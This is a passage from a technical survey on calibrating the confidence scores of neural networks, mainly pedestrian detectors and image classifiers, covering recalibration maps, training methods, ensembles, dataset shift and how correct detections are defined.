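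Rossellini and colleagues designed the cutoff calibration error as a compromise for decisions with a threshold. For every interval of scores, it adds up y − p over the outputs in that interval and divides by the total number of outputs. The error is the largest absolute value for any interval. In the first table, the value for scores above 0.8 is −0.030. If the car accepts those boxes and uses its fallback for the rest, it accepts 30 more false boxes than the scores imply for every 1,000 boxes in total. The largest absolute value for any combination of neighbouring bins is 0.054, for scores above 0.4.

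A guarantee without assumptions has a wide margin. With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the proven margin is 0.22 in either direction, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about five million cases. The real sampling error is usually much smaller, but a safety case that relied on the proven margin would need data on that scale.

### Measures that reward hiding information

Developers who choose between components by their ECE on a test set may pick the less informative one. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A component that reports them exactly has an ECE of at least 1/3 without bins, because each score occurs once and is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. A component that always reports 0.5 has an ECE close to 0 on a large test set. Binning reduces the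 difference but does not remove it. For all the measures Hartline, Hu and Wu knew of, replacing every score with the average score never increases the measured error, and often lowers it.

A calibration measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. One such measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, splits the outputs at a random score and adds up p − y on each side, where p is the score and y is the outcome. It then squares the two sums, adds them, divides by N², where N is the number of outputs, and averages the result over all possible splits. The expected value is the sum of two terms. The first is never negative and is 0 for the true probabilities, and the second does not depend on the scores, so no component can get a lower expected error than one that reports the true probabilities. The measure is quick to compute because its slowest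 step is sorting the scores. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) defines the same requirement for forecasts made one after another, where each can depend on earlier outcomes.

A truthful calibration measure doesn't reward uninformative scores, but it hardly penalises them either. On a fixed set of cases, a component that always reported the exact average of the true probabilities would do as well as one that reported each probability correctly. Detector A and the restated B also tie, both with an averaged two-bin error of 0 on their 1,000 frames.

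## Recalibrating a trained network

Engineers usually correct miscalibrated scores without changing the network. They use labelled data held back from training to fit a function that maps the network's scores to better calibrated ones. This takes little compute and often removes most of the measured calibration error. How much it can correct depends partly on how the scores went wrong.

### How training produces overconfidence

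On a training image that a network already classifies correctly, raising its confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the log loss from 0.105 to 0.010. On a new image that the network gets wrong, the same change raises the loss from 2.3 to 4.6 if there are two classes. If the network is right on every training image but on only 73% of new ones, the higher confidence lowers the training loss but raises the average loss on new images from 0.70 to 1.25.

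Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and saw it become more accurate while its probabilities got worse. Partway through training, they cut the step size to a tenth, and both the error rate and the log loss on test images dropped immediately. The test loss then rose again, but the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

Guo and colleagues also varied the design of their networks. Deeper and wider networks had a larger ECE, as did networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers during training. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration, and continued to do so well after accuracy had peaked. They do not claim that these choices cause miscalibration. Across 19 combinations of network and dataset, including some that classify documents, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%.

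This finding dates from 2017, and some newer networks are underconfident instead. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner tested ConvNeXt, a recent design, on ImageNet. It was right on 86.2% of the images but had an ECE of 0.094, because its confidence was too low. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of only 0.038. The study did not isolate the cause, which could be the design, the much larger training sets or the training methods. Lane cites work showing that logistic regression, a very simple classifier, is overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters, so memorised training data cannot be the whole explanation for overconfidence.

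### Scaling the logits

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it. The engineer keeps the network's weights fixed and picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out data. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change.

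Softmax turns the earlier logits of 4, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and background into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Suppose 100 held-out images have these logits, and 74 of them show a pedestrian, 16 a cyclist and 10 neither. Dividing the logits by T = 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 10.04, so the new probabilities are 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100. The average log loss falls from 0.95 to 0.75.

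Guo and colleagues show that the best temperature is the one at which the average logit of the true class equals the average logit expected under the model's probabilities. In the example, the true classes have an average logit of 0.74 × 4 + 0.16 × 1 = 3.12. The expected average is 3.79 under the original probabilities and 3.11 under those for T = 2, so the best temperature is just below 2.

One temperature cannot correct every pattern of errors. The network discussed earlier gave 0.80 to clear road, 0.19 to a plastic bag and 0.01 to a pedestrian, but the real frequencies were 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. A temperature of about 2.5 raises the pedestrian to 0.10, but it also lowers clear road to 0.58 and raises the bag to 0.32. Vector scaling can correct this case because it fits a separate factor and shift for each class. Matrix scaling computes each new logit as a weighted sum of all the old ones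 plus a shift. With K classes, vector scaling has 2K parameters and matrix scaling has K(K + 1).

Platt scaling recalibrates yes-or-no outputs, such as whether a box contains a pedestrian. It fits two numbers, a and b, by minimising log loss, and replaces the original score with σ(az + b), where z is the log-odds of the original score and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. The factor a plays the same role as 1/T in temperature scaling. The shift b is useful because temperature scaling always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, even if only 30% of the boxes with that score contain a pedestrian.

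Some software applies Platt scaling to the probability instead of its log-odds. No choice of a and b then leaves the scores unchanged, so the scaling distorts even a component that is already calibrated. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions in 13 experiments with yes-or-no image classifiers. Platt scaling lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.034 with log-odds and 0.011 with probabilities.

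### Binning, isotonic regression and splines

Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the fraction of held-out outputs in its bin that were right. This fraction minimises squared error within the bin. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the map and has one parameter per bin. The detector in the ECE example would output 0.14, 0.30, 0.46, 0.60 or 0.90 for its five bins.

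Isotonic regression also produces a staircase, but the data determine where the steps are. Among all staircases that never go down as the score rises, it finds the one with the lowest squared error. Suppose equal numbers of outputs have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 50%, 70%, 60% and 90% of them are correct, respectively. Accuracy falls between 0.7 and 0.8, so the algorithm merges those two groups and assigns 0.65 to both scores. The number of steps has no fixed limit. As a result, isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves order, but it overfits more easily than Platt scaling (*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, 2025).

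If the lowest step contains no real objects in the held-out data, isotonic regression assigns it a probability of exactly 0. Bayesian fusion multiplies odds, so a single 0 would cancel the evidence from every other sensor.

Splines replace the staircase with a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. The engineer fits the curve by minimising log loss or squared error plus a penalty on how sharply it bends. The size of this penalty matters more than the number of parameters. Another version sorts the outputs by score and fits a spline to the running total of correct outputs, because the total is less noisy than the individual results. The slope of this curve is the recalibrated probability, so if the total rises by 18 over 20 outputs, the probability is 0.9.

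### Which maps work best

Guo and colleagues fitted their maps for CIFAR-100 on 5,000 held-out images and tested them on another 10,000. These are the results for the 110-layer ResNet:

| Map | Parameters for 100 classes | ECE | Test images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 27.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1.3% | 27.8% |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 1.3% | 27.8% |
| Histogram binning | One per bin and class | 2.7% | 34.8% |
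| Isotonic regression | One per step and class | 5.0% | 28.4% |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 25.5% | 38.8% |

Matrix scaling has about two parameters for every held-out image, so it overfitted and made calibration worse. Histogram binning reduced expected calibration error (ECE) but misclassified more images, because recalibrating each class separately can change which class has the highest score. The ECE values were computed with 15 bins, and binning can understate the remaining error.

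*CalArena* covers nearly 2,000 experiments, most on tabular data. Berta and colleagues rank the maps by how much they lower the Brier score. A map cannot add information to the scores it transforms, so it can lower the Brier score only by improving calibration, and any loss of discrimination raises the Brier score. Ranking by ECE would miss that loss. In 20 experiments with image classifiers, histogram binning with bins that hold equal numbers of examples reduced ECE by 6.7 percentage points but raised the Brier score by 0.051 and lowered accuracy by 10.9 points.

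In the same 20 experiments, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.041. Structured matrix scaling lowered it the most, by 0.052. It has as many parameters as matrix scaling, but adds penalties whose strength depends on the number of classes and held-out cases. Without suitable penalties, matrix scaling raised the Brier score by 0.101. More flexible maps therefore help only if they are constrained or the data are plentiful. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) found the same on 104 yes-or-no datasets, where adding a third, quadratic parameter to Platt scaling helped only with larger calibration sets.

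The ranking also depends on the task. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016 and the vision transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. Splines and a version of isotonic regression that preserves the predicted class did even better. But on four sets of medical images, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable. A developer of a pedestrian detector would have to repeat the comparison on road data.

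### Methods that act during training

Label smoothing is one method that is meant to produce better scores from the start. With ten classes and a strength of 0.05, it sets the training target at 0.955 for the true class and 0.005 for each of the others. A network that fits these targets perfectly gives a class with real probability q a score of 0.95q + 0.005. An output that is right 99.9% of the time therefore gets a score of about 0.954, which implies a 4.6% risk of error instead of 0.1%.

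Focal loss multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the score on the true class, so images the network already classifies confidently add very little to the loss. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, point out that neither label smoothing nor focal loss is a proper scoring rule, so a network trained with either would generally not learn the true probabilities, even with unlimited data.

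Calibration losses add a penalty for miscalibration to the log loss. Their effect varies between networks. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025), which promotes a competing method, reports that one such penalty left a ResNet's ECE on ImageNet at about 3.6%, but a vision transformer's ECE was 10.8% with the penalty and 5.6% without it.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks and concluded that label smoothing, focal loss and similar methods are not needed if the engineer recalibrates afterwards. Label smoothing can also damage the ranking of the confidence scores, as Zhu and colleagues found, and recalibration does not restore it.

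A training method can still help if it improves the network itself. Horowitz and Gal add a penalty when the network gives different predictions for images that it represents similarly. The penalty reduces errors that differ between such images. It does not reduce overconfidence that the images share, but temperature scaling can correct that. After temperature scaling, their method had the lowest log loss of seven training-time methods in seven of eight image and tabular settings. Its ECE before recalibration was less competitive.

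A deep ensemble averages its networks' predictions, which lowers the confidence wherever the networks disagree. This helps if the networks are overconfident, but if they are already calibrated, the average can be underconfident, as with the two averaged classifiers in the section on forecast quality. This may explain why studies disagree about ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles were not necessarily better calibrated than their members, but in their own tests ensembling improved calibration whichever other methods they used.

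An engineer can also recalibrate an ensemble, either before or after averaging its members' predictions. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) warns that scaling the members before averaging can change the predicted class. Suppose one network gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.999 and two others give 0.2. The average is 0.47, so the ensemble predicts no pedestrian. With a temperature of 2, the three probabilities become 0.97, 0.33 and 0.33. The average rises to 0.55, and the ensemble predicts a pedestrian. Engineers therefore need to retest the ensemble's accuracy after scaling its members.

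The main drawback of ensembles is that five networks need about five times the computing power of one on every frame. Dropout sampling trains only one network, but Henne and colleagues ran it 100 times per image in their benchmark, once for each prediction. Neither Roschewitz and colleagues nor Horowitz and Gal included dropout sampling in their comparisons.

### What a map of the scores cannot repair

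Recalibration has limits even when driving conditions exactly match those in the calibration data. A strictly increasing map doesn't change the ranking of the scores, and no map can separate outputs that have the same score, as all of detector B's do.

A single recalibration map cannot correct groups that err in opposite directions. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.9 to equal numbers of pedestrians and cyclists, and is right on 96% of the pedestrians and 76% of the cyclists. It is right 86% of the time overall, so recalibration changes 0.9 to 0.86. The gap between score and accuracy shrinks from 14 percentage points to 10 for cyclists, but grows from 6 to 10 for pedestrians. The scores are now calibrated overall, but they still imply a 14% error rate for cyclists when the actual rate is 24%.

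Separate maps for the two classes would solve this, because the detector outputs the class it has predicted. The problem is harder if the groups differ in something the system does not output, such as glare. Lane describes a diagram that can reveal hidden groups by using features of the input to split the outputs in each bin into two groups whose accuracies differ as much as possible. This requires access to those features, and a map that used them would be another learned component to test, rather than a simple correction of the score.

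### Sampling error in the fitted map

The recalibration map is estimated from limited data. In the ECE example, the lowest bin held 50 boxes, of which 7 contained pedestrians. Histogram binning would therefore assign that bin a confidence of 0.14, with a standard error of 0.05. The map would look perfectly calibrated on the data used to fit it, because each bin's value is the frequency observed in that bin, so measuring the remaining error requires separate test data.

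Kumar and colleagues compared how much data different recalibration methods need to reduce the calibration error to ε, where the error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Scaling methods need a number of cases proportional to 1/ε², provided the chosen family contains a good enough map. Histogram binning with B bins needs a number proportional to B/ε². For 100 bins and an error of 0.02, scaling needs 2,500 cases and binning needs 250,000, ignoring constant factors. But a scaling method's remaining error is hard to verify because its scores vary continuously.

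Their scaling-binning method combines the two. The engineer splits the held-out data into three parts, fits a scaling map to the first, and uses the second to choose bins that hold equal numbers of outputs. For each bin, the method reports the average scaled score from the third part, whereas histogram binning would report the average outcome. The average score is much more stable. If the scaled scores in a bin are spread evenly between 0.88 and 0.92, the average of 50 of them has a standard error of about 0.002, compared with about 0.04 for the average of 50 outcomes, each 0 or 1.

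Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a chosen probability, the squared calibration error of the result is at most

2 × (the smallest squared error of any map in the family) + ε²,

if the number of cases is at least c(B log B + (log B)/ε²). For 100 bins and an error of 0.02, the terms without logarithms add up to only 2,600. In an experiment with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 bins per class, the calibration error was 35% lower than with histogram binning.

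The guarantee is less specific than a safety engineer would want because the proof gives no value for the constant c. The proof shows how the need for data grows but not how many images are enough. If no map in the family fits well, the first term stays large however much data the engineer collects. The proof also assumes the calibration data come from the same conditions as the outputs in use, so it does not cover a map fitted in dry weather and used in fog.

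## Calibration under image corruption and dataset shift

Engineers fit a recalibration map to held-out data, so it reflects how often outputs with each score were right on that data. On different data, outputs with the same score may be right more or less often. How far engineers can correct for this depends on what has changed.

### Covariate shift and label shift

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) distinguishes several causes of distribution shift in object detection. Under covariate shift, the inputs change, for example from clear to foggy weather, but the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. Under label shift, some classes become more or less common, as when one city has more pedestrians than another.

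Covariate shift would do no harm if each score equalled the probability of being right on that particular image. But calibration only requires the score to be right on average over all images that receive it. The detector in the earlier weather example gave every frame a score of 0.9 and was right on 92.5% of dry frames and 80% of rainy ones. With 20% rainy frames, it was right 90% of the time and therefore calibrated. In a month with 70% rainy frames, it would be right on

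0.3 × 92.5% + 0.7 × 80% = 83.75%

of them. Its error rate would rise from 10% to about 16%, although it works as well as before in each kind of weather. An engineer who knew the new mix could give the rainy calibration frames more weight and fit the map again. That does not help in fog if the calibration data contains no fog.

Label shift has a simpler correction. Suppose pedestrians and everything else look the same as before, but pedestrians become rarer. By Bayes' rule, the odds for each score change by the same factor, the new prior odds divided by the old ones. If 20% of a detector's candidate boxes contained pedestrians in the first city and 5% do in the second, the prior odds fall from 1:4 to 1:19, so the factor is 4/19. A box scored 0.8 had odds of 4:1, which become 16:19, a probability of 0.46. To correct the scores, the engineer needs only the new base rate and adds ln(4/19), or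 −1.56, to every log-odds. Platt scaling can do this through its shift b, but temperature scaling cannot.

The two kinds of shift often occur together. In four of the eight tasks that Roschewitz and colleagues studied, class frequencies changed along with the images. Their two sets of chest X-rays, for example, differed in scanners, patient populations and the share of patients with disease.

### Early measurements

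Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of confidence methods under shift. They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. They also tested a network that predicts ad clicks, replacing some of its input categories with random ones to simulate shift. Temperature scaling used temperatures fitted to undistorted data. The table gives the median ECE over the shifted test sets and, for images, the 75th percentile.

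| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

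Temperature scaling improved calibration on images, but much less under strong distortion, and it made the click predictions worse. Ensembles held up best on images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the original under medium or strong distortion, so the advantage of ensembles probably does not come from size alone.

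Ovadia and colleagues also tested networks on inputs outside the classes they were trained to identify. They trained networks to identify 10 classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them on a mixture of sequences from those classes and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions with confidence of 0.9 or higher were correct.

Two years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported more favourable results. As corruption increased, calibration deteriorated more slowly in two newer families, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, than in older designs. Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but usually better on heavily corrupted ones. The best-calibrated families on clean images remained among the best on shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues had found that good calibration on clean data usually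 did not carry over to shifted data, but they compared confidence methods on the same network, whereas the later study compared different networks.

Unlike the other families, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent had lower ECE as the images got worse. These networks were underconfident on clean images, and corruption partly offset this by raising their confidence relative to their accuracy. After temperature scaling on clean images removed the underconfidence, their ECE rose with corruption too.

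The likely cause was label smoothing, which only this family had been trained with. Smoothing lowers confidence, and when the researchers trained EfficientNets with different amounts of it, the amount that gave the lowest ECE depended on how corrupted the test images were. After temperature scaling, the network trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption.

### Newer classifiers that start underconfident

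The apparent exception of 2021 became common in later networks. Hekler and colleagues compared three newer classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet-50, a vision transformer and the Swin Transformer) on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Of these, 95 came from applying 19 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and motion blur, at five severities. The other two contained real photographs. ImageNet-V2 is a new sample collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

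On clean images, all three newer classifiers were more accurate than the older three but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt showed the same pattern in the earlier comparison with the vision transformer. As corruption became more severe, all six classifiers lost accuracy, and ECE rose for the older three but fell for the newer three. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, where ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older classifiers and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. On ImageNet-A, the older classifiers became much worse calibrated, while the calibration of the newer ones barely changed, although the way the photographs were chosen puts the ResNet-50 at a disadvantage.

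Recalibration reversed some of these gains. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images cut ConvNeXt's clean ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and still helped the newer classifiers at the two mildest severities. But compared with no recalibration, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth severity and by 0.034 at the fifth. Isotonic regression and splines also worsened EVA's calibration at these severities. Recalibration still helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-A. It generally helped the ResNet and the vision transformer under shift, because they were overconfident to begin with.

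Splines and isotonic regression, which are more flexible than temperature scaling, beat it on clean ImageNet, but at the highest corruption severity temperature scaling calibrated the vision transformer better than either. A more flexible map fits the clean data more closely, which helps little once the relation between score and accuracy has changed.

The unusual pattern did not extend to medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on photographs of skin lesions and applied 15 kinds of corruption. ECE then rose along with the error rate for all four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the behaviour on ImageNet comes from how the newer networks were trained, particularly on huge collections of similar images, and not from their design. A driving company that retrains ConvNeXt on its own road images therefore cannot assume that the model's ECE will fall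 in fog. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE of the four on the corrupted skin images, and Hekler and colleagues recommend it where calibration matters.

### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found much larger failures. They studied 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers describing it. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. For each task, they froze the encoder and trained only a small classifier, which assigns a class based on those numbers.

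The researchers added three kinds of corruption to four classification datasets, at five severities: synthetic cloud with shadows, sensor noise, and the blur caused by a moving satellite. On the two datasets that contain only colour images, so that every encoder received identical input, specialised and general encoders were equally well calibrated until the corruption began:

| Average ECE | Clean | Cloud, severity 1 | Cloud, severity 3 | Cloud, severity 5 |
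|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised encoders | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| General encoders | 0.024 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Across all four datasets, the encoders' average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at cloud severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. Sensor noise was even more damaging, and blur much less so. Almost every encoder became overconfident.

Clean test results were also a poor guide for choosing an encoder. Lehmann and colleagues compared encoder rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Between clean images and cloud severity 3, τ was 0.39 for accuracy but 0.07 for ECE. Buyers rarely have calibration figures even for clean images. Lehmann and colleagues found no calibration measure in any of 152 papers that introduce models of this kind.

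They then tried three remedies:

- **Temperature scaling**, fitted on 400 clean images, changed almost nothing. At cloud severity 3, the average ECE of the specialised encoders over the four datasets went from 0.400 to 0.403.
- **Ensembles** of five small classifiers gave uneven results. At severity 5, the ensemble lowered one encoder's ECE by 0.18 but raised another's by 0.03.
- **A Gaussian process**, which replaces the single fitted classifier with a distribution over possible ones, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

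The ensembles may have done worse than those of Ovadia and colleagues because all five members used the same frozen encoder, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained ten complete networks separately. If cloud distorts the encoder's output for an image, every member receives the same distorted output.

On clean images, abstaining on the 10% of outputs with the lowest confidence made the remaining ones more accurate. This gain shrank to nothing as corruption increased, and for a few encoders the remaining outputs were slightly less accurate than the full set. The excess area under the risk-coverage curve, which measures how far the confidence ranking is from perfect, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3. Shift can therefore damage discrimination as well as calibration, so relying on ranking alone does not protect a safety case from shift.

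The reason the specialised encoders did worse is uncertain. Corruption changed their descriptions of an image less than it changed those of the general encoders, but it reduced their accuracy just as much. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the small classifier's input therefore gave no sign of a problem, so its confidence stayed high. About 14% of the specialised encoders' outputs were wrong, had a confidence above 0.9 and came from images whose descriptions had changed more than usual, compared with 6% for the general encoders. But this is a correlation across 15 encoders, and one of them, Panopticon, was not especially overconfident even though its descriptions changed little. The two groups also differ in design, size and training method. All the corruptions were synthetic, and retraining the encoders themselves might have given different results.

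### Why ECE fell in one study and rose in the other

The two studies agree on the direction of the change. In both, shift raised confidence relative to accuracy. Whether this raises or lowers ECE depends on where the network starts. Suppose a shift adds 0.10 to the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and the gap is the same at every score, so that ECE is its absolute value:

| Network | Gap on clean images | Gap after the shift | Change in ECE |
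|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | −0.09 | +0.01 | 0.09 to 0.01 |
| Overconfident | +0.04 | +0.14 | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| Either one, recalibrated on clean images | 0 | +0.10 | 0 to 0.10 |

Recalibration lowers the overconfident network's ECE after the shift from 0.14 to 0.10, but raises the underconfident network's to 0.10. EVA resembles the network in the first row, and the older classifiers resemble the one in the second.

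Two encoders in the satellite study support this explanation. Prithvi and Swin-Tiny had the two highest clean ECEs of the 16, at 0.062 and 0.064. At cloud severity 3, Prithvi's ECE was 0.59, while Swin-Tiny's was 0.09, the lowest of the 16. Temperature scaling lowered Prithvi's ECE by 0.066 at that severity and raised Swin-Tiny's by 0.069. Both were overconfident under heavy cloud, so the temperature fitted on clean images must have lowered Prithvi's confidence and raised Swin-Tiny's. This implies that Prithvi was overconfident on clean images and Swin-Tiny was underconfident. Their clean ECEs did not show this difference because ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

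The starting point is only part of the explanation, because Hekler and colleagues found that shift also pushed the newer classifiers less far towards overconfidence than the older ones. A few points of underconfidence cannot offset a large drop in accuracy, and at cloud severity 5 Swin-Tiny's ECE had risen as well, to 0.32.

A detector can be overconfident that a box is empty and therefore give it too low a score. In Taylor and colleagues' fog test, for example, boxes with low scores contained objects more often than those scores implied.

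If an engineer deliberately kept a network underconfident as a margin for bad weather, a fallback would trigger too often in good weather, and the margin would suit only one severity of shift. The network's accuracy still falls in fog, even when its ECE there is low.

### Maps that respond to the input

The map can instead change with the input, and Roschewitz and colleagues describe several attempts at this. One fits the map on randomly altered images, which helps only if the alterations resemble the real shift. Another learns a temperature for each of several known environments, so it needs labelled data from all of them. Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's internal features are from those of familiar images.

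In their own tests on real shifts, such methods were not necessarily much better than simple ones. For a single network, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images, pictures of textures, to the calibration set, whichever map they used. For ensembles, recalibrating each member before averaging worked better, without the extra images. Starting from a network already trained on a very large collection of images also improved calibration, with and without shift. But most gains under shift came with worse calibration on familiar data, as with the Gaussian process.

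Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tested a map of this kind on a small physical racing car. A network looks at one camera image and predicts the probability that the car will still be on course up to 50 frames later. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses recent images and reconstructs them. It has learned only from normal driving, so it reconstructs unusual images poorly. The reconstruction error becomes an anomaly score ρ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no more error than on an average normal image. Another score, δ, measures unusual steering patterns and uncertainty about how the scene will develop. The temperature is then

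T = T_k × exp(w_ρ ρ + w_δ δ),

where T_k is an ordinary temperature for predictions k frames ahead, and the weights w_ρ and w_δ are at least 0. As an illustration, let T_k and w_ρ be 1 and δ be 0. A prediction of 0.95 stays at 0.95 on a normal image, falls to 0.86 when ρ is 0.5, and falls to 0.75 when ρ is 1.

The weights were fitted on artificially altered data, such as images with added fog or frost. The car was then tested under four conditions absent from that data: darkness, blur, noise in the steering and throttle commands, and processing delays. Each prediction was also averaged over the original image and eight slightly altered copies.

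| ECE | Darkness | Blur | Noisy commands | Delays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
| Density-aware calibration | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Anomaly-informed calibration | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |

Averaging over altered copies alone reached 0.162, which accounted for much of the improvement. Adding ρ lowered this to 0.116, and adding δ as well made no significant difference. Noisy commands and delays do not alter the images directly, but they push the car off its usual line, so the camera soon records unfamiliar views.

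The prediction network's confidence barely distinguished normal from abnormal images, with an AUROC of 0.54 (chance is 0.5), while the reconstruction error reached 0.83. This result supports looking for shift in the input instead of in the confidence score.

The method still leaves an ECE of 0.165 in darkness, which is far too high for a fallback that must distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk. Even in normal driving, the ECE was 0.121. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature cannot move a prediction across 0.5. If the car stayed on course in only 30% of the dark scenes with a prediction of 0.9, the corrected value would still be above 0.5. A better temperature also cannot restore the information that darkness removes. The network's AUROC for separating safe from unsafe cases fell from 0.94 in normal driving to 0.68 in darkness, and to 0.55 for predictions 50 frames ahead.

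Mao and colleagues also have to assume that two disturbances with the same anomaly scores are equally dangerous when the prediction is the same. This is plausible for dim light and blur. But a harmless poster beside the track could raise the reconstruction error, and a patch of oil might not raise it until the car had begun to slide.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. The relevant confidence is then the probability that the whole task will succeed. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) studied four such models in simulation. For each part of a movement, such as a wrist rotation, the models give every option in a list a probability and choose one. Zollo and Zemel's confidence score was the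 average probability of the chosen options, calculated before the first movement.

This score has a weaker basis than a classifier's because training fits the probabilities to the next movement, not to whether the task succeeds. The score also depends on wording, so "pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug" can produce different scores. Zollo and Zemel found that averaging over several phrasings consistently reduced calibration error across models and tasks. They also found that some parts of the movement were overconfident and others underconfident, and proposed a separate Platt scaling for each.

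*VLAConf* (2026) adds tests under shift, with changes to objects, layout, camera position, lighting and background in the LIBERO suites of simulated tasks. Its confidence estimates remained informative, but only after the researchers had refitted Platt scaling on labelled trials from each shifted suite. The tests therefore show that the scores still help predict success, but not that scaling fitted before the shift would remain correct. A robot that enters a darker room would have to rely on that earlier scaling, because it has no labelled trials from the room to refit it.

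Some dangerous errors remained even after refitting. For one model, π0.5, changes in lighting and in the meaning of the task produced a high log loss even though most trials succeeded, which suggests that a few trials failed at very high confidence. One failure at a confidence of 0.999 adds 6.9 to the total log loss, as much as about 690 successes at 0.99.

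## Confidence and position uncertainty in object detectors

A classifier gives one answer per image, which is either right or wrong. An object detector returns a list of boxes, and the correct number of boxes varies by image. To measure how often boxes with a score of 0.8 are right, evaluators have to decide what "right" means, which boxes to count and how to treat objects that have no box. These decisions change the measured calibration even for the same network.

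### What counts as a correct detection

A predicted box almost never exactly matches the one a human annotator drew. Evaluators usually compare the two by their intersection over union (IoU), the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger et al., 2020) reports tests of the same detectors on COCO with two IoU thresholds for counting a box as correct. For Faster R-CNN, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct boxes was 19% with a threshold of 0.6 and 32% with 0.75. For R-FCN, it was 12% and 26%. The confidence scores were identical in both tests, but many boxes that met the lower threshold did not meet the higher one.

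IoU is also much stricter for small objects. If a detector places a box 4 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 0.92 for an object 100 pixels wide but only 0.43 for one 10 pixels wide. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies person detection in infrared drone images, concludes that IoU fails as a test of correctness for such tiny objects.

The nuScenes driving benchmark uses distance instead. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) follows its rule and accepts a box if its centre is within 2 metres of the real object's centre. Under this rule, a detection that places a pedestrian 1.9 metres to the side counts as correct, although the error could move the pedestrian from the road to the pavement. A confidence score of 0.9 therefore has no definite meaning until the engineer states the matching rule.

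### Duplicate removal

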